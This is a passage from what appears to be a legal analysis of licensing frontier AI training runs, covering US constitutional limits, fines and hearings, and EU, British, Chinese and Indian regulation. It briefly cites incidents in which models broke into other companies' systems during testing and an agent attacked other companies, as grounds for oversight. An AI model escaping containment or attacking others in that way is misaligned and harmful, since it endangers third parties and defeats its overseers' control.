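The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, five to four, a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could get six months in jail. The Court objected that the owner had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before facing a penalty.

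Under the ruling, inspectors can still issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without suspecting any violation. The owner can object before handing anything over. If inspectors fear that someone will alter the records, they can guard the records until a hearing. For a surprise visit, they can get a warrant without telling the owner.

In a "closely regulated" industry, inspectors may not need a warrant. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his record of vehicles and parts, but he had neither. They checked identification numbers on some of the vehicles and parts and found that several were stolen. The Court upheld the inspection, holding that owners in such industries expect less privacy. It set three requirements: the government must have a substantial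 interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

Burger's lack of a license did not protect him from inspection, so a developer presumably couldn't avoid inspection by failing to apply for one. But it is uncertain whether frontier training would count as closely regulated. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Requiring a license is not enough to make an industry closely regulated, since every business in Los Angeles needs one. The Court also distinguished hotels, which criminals can misuse, from industries that are "intrinsically dangerous". Rory Little, writing for SCOTUSblog, reads this as apparently limiting the exception to dangerous industries.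 A developer would argue that its models, like hotel rooms, do harm only when someone misuses them.

The government can give a good answer by citing the incidents of 2026, when models broke into other companies' systems during testing with no criminal customer involved. It also matters little that AI regulation is new. In *Burger*, the Supreme Court repeated its earlier warning that if only long-regulated industries qualified, the results would be absurd for new and hazardous industries such as nuclear power.

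Lower courts have also applied the exception more broadly than *Patel* suggests. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte*, the Ninth Circuit allowed warrantless inspections of a massage business, and Open Casebook reports that several appeals courts treat food and drug inspections the same way. But New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in 1992, according to a note in Louisiana State University's online copy of *Burger*. A state AI office there might need warrants even if a federal office did not.

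Officials could probably inspect frontier training without a warrant under a detailed federal statute that set a regular schedule and confined inspectors to security, training logs and shutdown tests. The Supreme Court has upheld warrantless inspections under a mining law that required at least four a year. The case for them is weaker when a company only rents out chips. Congress should provide for warrants anyway. A training run lasts months, so waiting for a warrant would hinder officials little, and applying in secret would preserve the surprise.

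### Who is entitled to a hearing

If inspectors find a breach, the office may want to revoke the license. The Constitution forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, and a license can be property for this purpose even if the government would not have to compensate the holder for its market value.

The test comes from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year contract, and the university declined to renew it without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because he had only hoped for another year and lacked the required "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it.

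An applicant for a training license could make such a claim if the statute required officials to license every developer who meets the published criteria, but the claim would be much weaker if the statute only allowed them to do so. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would recognize an interest in a model before it exists, but they warn that money spent preparing for a run could create an expectation of such an interest.

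A license holder is in a stronger position. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a girl had ridden her bicycle into a clergyman's car in Georgia. Because he had no insurance, the state would suspend his driver's license unless he deposited money to cover the damages she claimed. Officials would not consider whether he was at fault. The Court held that before suspending his license, they had to find a reasonable possibility that he would owe damages.

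Courts decide how much procedure a license holder is due by applying the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the importance of the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. A developer halfway through a training run has a great deal at stake. The risk of a mistake is also high, because officials with little technical experience may misread a log that the company's engineers could quickly explain. In an ordinary case, therefore, the office should show the developer its evidence and consider the reply before revoking the license.

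The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, also requires an agency to tell a license holder in writing what it did wrong and give it an opportunity to comply before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke the license. A developer that had left a copy of the weights on an unprotected server could keep its license by securing the server. The agency does not have to give this warning if the violation was willful, such as deliberately understating the size of a training run, or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

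The act also complicates Mark and Scher's recommendation that licenses lapse unless the holder renews them, so that nobody acquires an indefinite entitlement. If a holder applies to renew in time, the act keeps a federal license for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides. A license for a single training run would largely avoid this problem, since it could end with the run. Congress could also write an exception.

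### Emergency suspension

Officials may sometimes suspend a license before holding a hearing, as with Chicago's spoiled poultry. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could do this without a prior hearing, because the state had some evidence against him and needed to protect the integrity of the sport. But the Court found it unconstitutional that the state had not guaranteed him a prompt hearing afterwards.

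The public has a much greater interest in stopping an agent that is attacking other companies than in keeping horse racing honest. Mark and Scher likewise expect courts to allow suspension without a full prior hearing in an emergency. The office would still need evidence about the particular run, and a judge or independent official would have to be ready to hear the developer within days.

Ordinary proceedings can easily outlast a training run. Even in the fast process for pilots grounded by the Federal Aviation Administration in an emergency, an independent board has 60 days to decide the appeal. On that schedule, a dispute that began on day 30 of the 87-day run in the earlier example would end on day 90. If training continued in the meantime, the company would finish its model before the ruling. If the office suspended the run, the company would leave a $1 billion cluster idle for 60 days,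 at a cost of about $33 million, even if it won.

Whoever decides what happens in the meantime therefore largely decides the case. Officials can reduce the harm of a wrong decision by suspending only the dangerous part of the run. For example, they might forbid reinforcement learning with tools but let the company keep training the model on text. The company can also save a checkpoint before stopping and resume from it later.

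An office may struggle to ask new questions in time. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs White House approval before putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher calculate that getting approval can take up to 208 days, more than twice the length of the training run. The requirement would apply even if there were fewer than ten frontier developers, because the rules presume that a requirement in a general regulation reaches at least ten. Congress would have to exempt the office from the Act to avoid this delay.

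### Fines and the right to a jury

Many agencies used to impose fines through their own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not do this for securities fraud. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in the kinds of cases that English common law courts once heard, and the Court considered a suit seeking fines for fraud to be one of them, mainly because the fines are meant to punish.

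An AI licensing office could argue that it may fine a developer without a jury for training a model without a license, because no common law court ever tried anyone for that. In 1977 the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace safety rules, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. The argument is reasonable for a missing license but weaker for false statements in an application, which closely resemble fraud, or for careless containment, which resembles negligence.

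Congress can avoid the uncertainty by copying the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). News reports in 2018 revealed abuses of location data that phone companies had sold, and in 2024 the commission ordered fines of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon. An appeals court threw out AT&T's fine because no jury had decided the case, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026).

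The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains why the Federal Communications Commission won, eight to one. Its orders to pay a fine aren't binding. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department must prove the whole case to a jury, which owes no deference to the commission's findings. Until the jury decides, the company owes no interest, and the commission may not hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings.

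That last feature would create a problem for a licensing office, which would want to consider an unpaid fine when the same company next applied for a license. If it did, the order would have consequences before a jury had heard the case, and the reasoning in *AT&T* might not cover the order. The office should instead consider the conduct that led to the fine, and prove it again in the licensing proceeding. Revoking a license probably doesn't require a jury, because it protects the public from future danger and doesn't take money as punishment, though a company could argue that a particular revocation was really a penalty.

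The FCC's procedure is also slow. Eight years passed between the news reports and the Supreme Court's ruling, enough time for more than thirty 87-day training runs. The procedure also lets the Justice Department drop a case by declining to sue. Congress could instead let an agency bring its own lawsuits, an option the Congressional Research Service describes. That would suit an office whose targets may have allies in the White House.

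### Whether $1 million a day would deter anyone

A licensing law could fine unlicensed training at $1 million a day, the minimum fine in Hawley's S. 2938. A company would then owe $90 million for a 90-day run if officials proved that it trained on all 90 days. The expected fine would be that amount multiplied by the chance of detection.

For comparison, *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the most capable models cost over $100 million to train, and that training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a 2025 model, cost about $500 million to train.

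| Chance of detection | Expected fine at $1 million a day | Share of a $1 billion training cost | Daily fine needed to cancel a $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.5 million | 0.45% | $111 million |
| 10% | $9 million | 0.9% | $56 million |
| 25% | $22.5 million | 2.25% | $22 million |
| 50% | $45 million | 4.5% | $11 million |
| 90% | $81 million | 8.1% | $6 million |

Even with a 90% chance of detection, the expected fine adds only about 8% to the cost of training. The company pays that cost with or without a license, so it will compare the expected fine with what it gains by not applying. If applying only means leaving the cluster idle for 60 days, the gain is about $33 million, and a fine of $1 million a day outweighs it once the chance of detection exceeds 37%. If finishing two months before a competitor is worth $500 million, as in the last column, the fine is far too small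 even if detection is certain.

Raising it to $56 million a day could violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 that a man had tried to take out of the country without reporting it. The money was lawfully his, and the Court found the forfeiture grossly disproportionate to a reporting offense. The Court has not decided whether the ban protects companies. If it does, a developer that safely trained a harmless model, and whose only offense was failing to apply for a license, could make a similar argument against a $5 billion fine.

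It seems better to take away what the company hoped to gain. A court could forbid it to use, sell or build on the unlicensed model, and order it to delete the weights if they were dangerous. The risk of losing its next license would also deter a company that plans to train models for decades. These sanctions would do less to deter a company close to bankruptcy, or one that expected a single model to give it a decisive lead. For these cases, the law needs criminal penalties for executives who knowingly ordered the unlicensed training run.

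### Capture by the licensed companies

Regulators sometimes end up serving the companies they regulate, a problem called capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. American aviation seems to support him. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline, received 79 applications from would-be scheduled carriers between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

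The board could refuse a newcomer on the ground that the public did not need another airline. A training license that any developer can get by meeting published safety standards would be harder for incumbents to exploit. They could still press for standards that only they can afford to meet, and an office with few experts of its own would depend on them for advice.

Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. *Certified Safe* defends its aviation model by pointing out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. But that figure leaves out the 346 people killed in Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. An AI office that let laboratories certify their own containment would run the same risk.

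Judges can overturn an agency's refusal of a license as arbitrary if it ignores the evidence, and the refused company may have a constitutional claim if officials treated it worse than similar companies for no rational reason. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot easement across a homeowner's land before connecting her to the water supply, though it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue. Mark and Scher think such a claim is very unlikely to overturn the refusal of an AI license, but they advise officials to document their evidence in case they refuse some developers more often than others.

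Nobody has an equivalent incentive to challenge a license that officials should have refused, because the applicant has what it wanted and the people at risk may never hear of the decision. Congress could require the office to publish its reasons for every license, with security details removed, and let outsiders challenge licenses in court. It could also ban senior officials from working for a license holder for several years after they leave the office, although that would make it harder for the office to hire engineers from the few companies where people learn how frontier training works.

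## Permission to train outside the United States

Most of the legal obstacles described so far come from the American Constitution, so a foreign legislature wouldn't face them, though it would face others. The European Union, Britain, China and India have each tried to control some part of AI development. None of the measures described below requires a developer to get a license before a training run.

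### Why the EU's AI Act is not a training license

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models itself and update the threshold.

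Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these risks include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. A training license would impose many of the same duties.

A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the Commission's guidelines apply this duty to the planning phase, because companies allocate computing power well in advance. Officials may therefore hear about a run before it starts, but they can't refuse it. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Under the European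 Commission's *Article 52*, a developer that fails to persuade officials has more duties but can continue training.

The act therefore imposes duties and sanctions, but it contains no general ban on training and does not require official permission to train. Under Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. One reason, given in a recital, is respect for the freedom of science. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, concludes that training falls outside the act, but argues that a model may come under it if the company uses the model internally. According to the European Commission, the rules for general-purpose models apply to those placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. On that reading, a laboratory that trained a model in Texas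 solely for its staff there would have no obligations under the act.

The early notification duty fits awkwardly with the exemption for development. The best reading is probably that a company takes on duties during training if it plans to sell the model in Europe. A company that later decided to keep the model for itself could then argue that the duties had lapsed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

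The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce the model's risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, nearly seven times what it would owe for a 90-day run at $1 million a day.

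*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. Officials may ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that employees have. They may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the company from learning how officials test its model, but creates a gap in the records that help detect theft.

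In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the act. This power resembles the veto over release in S. 5616, except that officials must first point to a violation.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set of requests dealt with safety, security and outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission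 was building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want officials to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. Three months passed between the first requests and Uuk's report, long enough to complete the 87-day training run in the earlier example.

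### Malgieri and Pasquale's case for licensing

While the act was still a draft, the law professors Malgieri and Pasquale proposed that the EU go further. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they argued that a public authority should approve high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and credit, before companies sell them. A developer would have to show that its system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. An earlier version of the paper, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), called this a "presumption of unlawfulness".

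They argue that fines come too late and that large companies treat them as a cost of doing business. Regulators also have far less money and expertise than the companies they supervise, so it makes sense for the companies to produce the evidence. License fees could help fund the regulators. The authority could keep its workload manageable by starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices.

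Their most original argument for checking products before release is that a later ban can harm users. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a chatbot that many people treated as a friend, and later ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but some users suffered distress. Once people depend on a product, officials may harm them whether they ban it or leave it alone, and a check before release avoids that dilemma.

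That is a good reason to act before release but not before training, because nobody depends on a model that doesn't exist yet. Most of the five requirements also make little sense before training. For example, whether a system discriminates in hiring depends on who uses it and how. The burden-of-proof argument applies better to training, since a developer knows much more about its own data center than officials do.

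### Whether the EU could require a training license

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that harmonize national rules so that the internal market works. A law under Article 114 must remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition, or prevent ones that are likely to arise, so the article does not give the EU a general power to regulate business. In 2000 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising, because banning advertisements on things like posters and ashtrays did nothing to help trade between member states.

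A license to train models for the European market could probably meet that test, since developers would otherwise face different national rules. The EU's chemicals law is a useful precedent. It relies on the same power and forbids companies to use certain dangerous substances, as well as sell them, without authorization. Its exemption for controlled research with less than a tonne a year is similar to a compute threshold.

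The argument is much weaker for a model that never leaves the laboratory, because preventing a catastrophe isn't an internal market aim and the treaties leave national security to the member states. But a member state would have trouble filling the gap, because the AI Act, according to its first recital, stops member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless the act itself allows it.

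### The Charter rights

An EU license would also have to respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 12 protects freedom of association, especially in political, trade union and civic matters, so it would do little for a commercial laboratory but more for an advocacy group. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against a Hungarian law that required groups with foreign funding above a set amount to register and publish their donors' names. A licensing office that demanded every supporter's name would face the same objection under EU law as under US law.

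Article 16 recognizes the freedom to conduct a business, which has no close equivalent in modern American constitutional law. A training license limits that freedom, but the Court allows many limits. In a 2013 case, the broadcaster Sky had paid for exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law required Sky to let other channels use short extracts in their news and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access, which was zero. The Court upheld the rule because it served the public's access to information and left Sky free to sell its rights.

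Sky also relied on Article 17, which protects property and requires fair compensation for taking it. That argument failed because Sky had bought the rights after the EU passed the rule. A developer that buys chips after the EU announces a training license would have the same difficulty.

Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact and be proportionate. A measure is proportionate if it helps to achieve a legitimate aim, no milder measure would achieve that aim equally well, and its burden does not outweigh its benefit. A requirement to protect the weights against theft would pass easily, but a requirement to defend every model against foreign intelligence services might fail the second condition, as it might fail the American proportionality test.

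European judges apply these steps less strictly than the wording suggests. On complex technical questions, they usually overturn a legislature's choice only if it is manifestly inappropriate. They also allow precautionary measures. The EU once banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might make human infections harder to treat, although its own scientific committee saw no immediate risk. Pfizer, the antibiotic's only producer, challenged the ban and lost in 2002. The court said that officials need not wait for proof of harm but may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. After the attack on Hugging Face, the EU could easily show that loss of control is more than hypothetical.

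### A restaurant's license and the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state and Britain. Article 11 protects freedom of association, but in 1981 the European Court of Human Rights held that Belgium could make doctors join a public body that supervises the profession, because such a body isn't an association under the Convention. By the same reasoning, a government could probably make developers join a public safety body, as long as they remained free to form their own groups.

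Property matters more to a license holder. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden* (1989) concerned a company that ran the restaurant Le Cardinal in Helsingborg. Tax inspectors found a discrepancy of about 93,000 kronor in alcohol sales in the accounts of the previous operator, which had the same owner. The county board gave the company only a serious warning, because the problem was almost three years old and nothing had gone wrong since. A national board overruled that decision. In July 1983 the county board revoked the alcohol license with immediate effect, and the company said it had to close the restaurant the next day.

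Sweden argued that a license to serve alcohol could not be a possession under Article 1 of Protocol 1, which protects property. The Court held that the economic interests in running the restaurant were possessions and that revoking the license interfered with them, without saying that the license itself was a possession. It still ruled unanimously against the company on this point. Because the company had kept the lease and the contents, the Court treated the revocation as a control on the use of property, which requires a fair balance but not necessarily compensation. Sweden had wide discretion in alcohol policy, so the revocation was allowed even though milder sanctions were available.

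The company did win on procedure: the right to a hearing before a tribunal was violated because no Swedish court could review whether the revocation was lawful. A European AI office could therefore stop a dangerous run immediately, but it would have to give the developer access to a court that could rule on whether the decision was legal, and not only to a claim for damages.

Governments sometimes lose property claims too. In 2008 the Court ruled for Megadat.com, a Moldovan internet provider that had lost its licenses after failing to report a change of address. It found the sanction far too harsh and noted that the regulator had treated other companies more leniently. An AI office that revoked a training license over a late form would be open to a similar challenge.

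### One condition under both systems

Suppose a license required every developer to give the government a copy of its finished weights.

An American court might treat this as a taking, like the raisin program in *Horne*, no matter how useful the copy was. But the federal government could usually keep the copy if it paid compensation.

A European court would probably not find a deprivation of property, because the developer keeps its own copy and can go on selling access. It would ask whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. The Commission's rules of July 2026 suggest that evaluators could instead examine the weights on the developer's own computers. If the court agreed that this would work as well, the condition would be unlawful even if the government paid compensation.

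Officials could reply that a dishonest company might show evaluators a different model from the one it uses. If judges deferred to that technical argument, the government could keep the copy and might not have to pay anything. The European test thus depends more on whether a condition is useful.

### British licenses for embryo research

Britain already licenses research on human embryos. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a license from a national authority. The authority can approve research only for purposes listed in the statute, such as understanding serious disease or treating infertility, and only if it is satisfied that the project needs embryos. Each research license covers one project and lasts at most three years.

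The authority cannot license some activities, such as keeping an embryo for more than 14 days. Research without a license can lead to two years in prison, and doing something that no license could permit can lead to ten.

In February 2016 the authority announced that Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, could edit genes in embryos to study their first days of development. She could not implant the embryos in a woman, and she needed an ethics committee's approval before she began editing. The authority did not have to decide whether gene editing was safe for future children, because the conditions ensured that no child would result. A training license could likewise require developers to confine a model whose later effects nobody can predict.

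The comparison has limits. An inspector can count 14 days, but can't look at a cluster and see what a model has learned. The rules on embryos also rest mainly on respect for the embryo, and they don't have to deal with the danger that an AI model might escape and attack other laboratories.

New technology overtook even this law, which defined an embryo by reference to fertilization. Scientists then learned to make embryos by cloning, without fertilization. In 2001 a campaigner persuaded the High Court that the law didn't cover cloned embryos, and Parliament quickly banned implanting them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2003 that the 1990 act had covered them all along, because Parliament had meant to regulate the whole field. Judges could hardly read a compute threshold that broadly, because a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations is below a threshold of 10²⁶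 whatever Parliament meant.

Some British politicians want to ban the most advanced AI. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill would make it a crime to develop systems that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would also restrict steps toward such systems and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI.

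The bill is unlikely to pass because Parliament rarely passes bills without the government's support. It also defines the systems it forbids by what they can do, so a developer might not know until after training whether its system is forbidden. The embryo law avoids that problem by requiring permission first and stating its absolute limits in terms researchers can check.

### China's filing rules

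China controls the public launch of AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued them under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which covers most public chatbots.

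The law calls this filing, but officials examine the application before launch and can send it back, so the process works much like a deployment license. By the end of 2024, officials had accepted about 300 services.

Under a technical standard from February 2024, applicants must sample their sources of training data and drop any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. They must also test at least 1,000 of the model's answers and find at least 90% of them acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The standard's list of risks begins with threats to the political system and socialist values, and also includes discrimination, privacy violations and inaccurate answers.

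The measures expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Under these rules, DeepSeek could train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything. The exclusion suits rules that are mainly about what the public reads, but it would not suit a law meant to prevent models from being stolen or escaping, because those risks also apply to models used only internally.

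The filing rules still influence training indirectly, since a company that plans a public launch will choose its data with the tests in mind. They would be nearly useless as a template for an American license, because they have officials judge the content of a model's answers, including their politics, and the First Amendment restricts that kind of review most strictly.

### India's two-week permission requirement

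In February 2024, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it answered that some experts had described his policies as fascist. An Indian minister publicly accused Google of breaking the country's internet rules. On March 1, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms in an advisory to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India.

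The advisory included no application procedure, definition of "unreliable" or timeline for officials to respond. After complaints from start-ups and investors, a minister said on social media that it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, although the text contained no such exception. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and instead asking companies to label unreliable output.

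The ministry had pointed to the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the rules made under it, which protect platforms from liability for what users post if the platforms take reasonable care. That condition gives officials some leverage over a social network, but it is hard to find a power to license AI models in the Act or its rules. A company that refused to apply could have argued that it had broken no law. Like the American government's request to OpenAI in June 2026, the advisory depended on companies' reluctance to risk refusing. The ministry withdrew the requirement before any court ruled on it.
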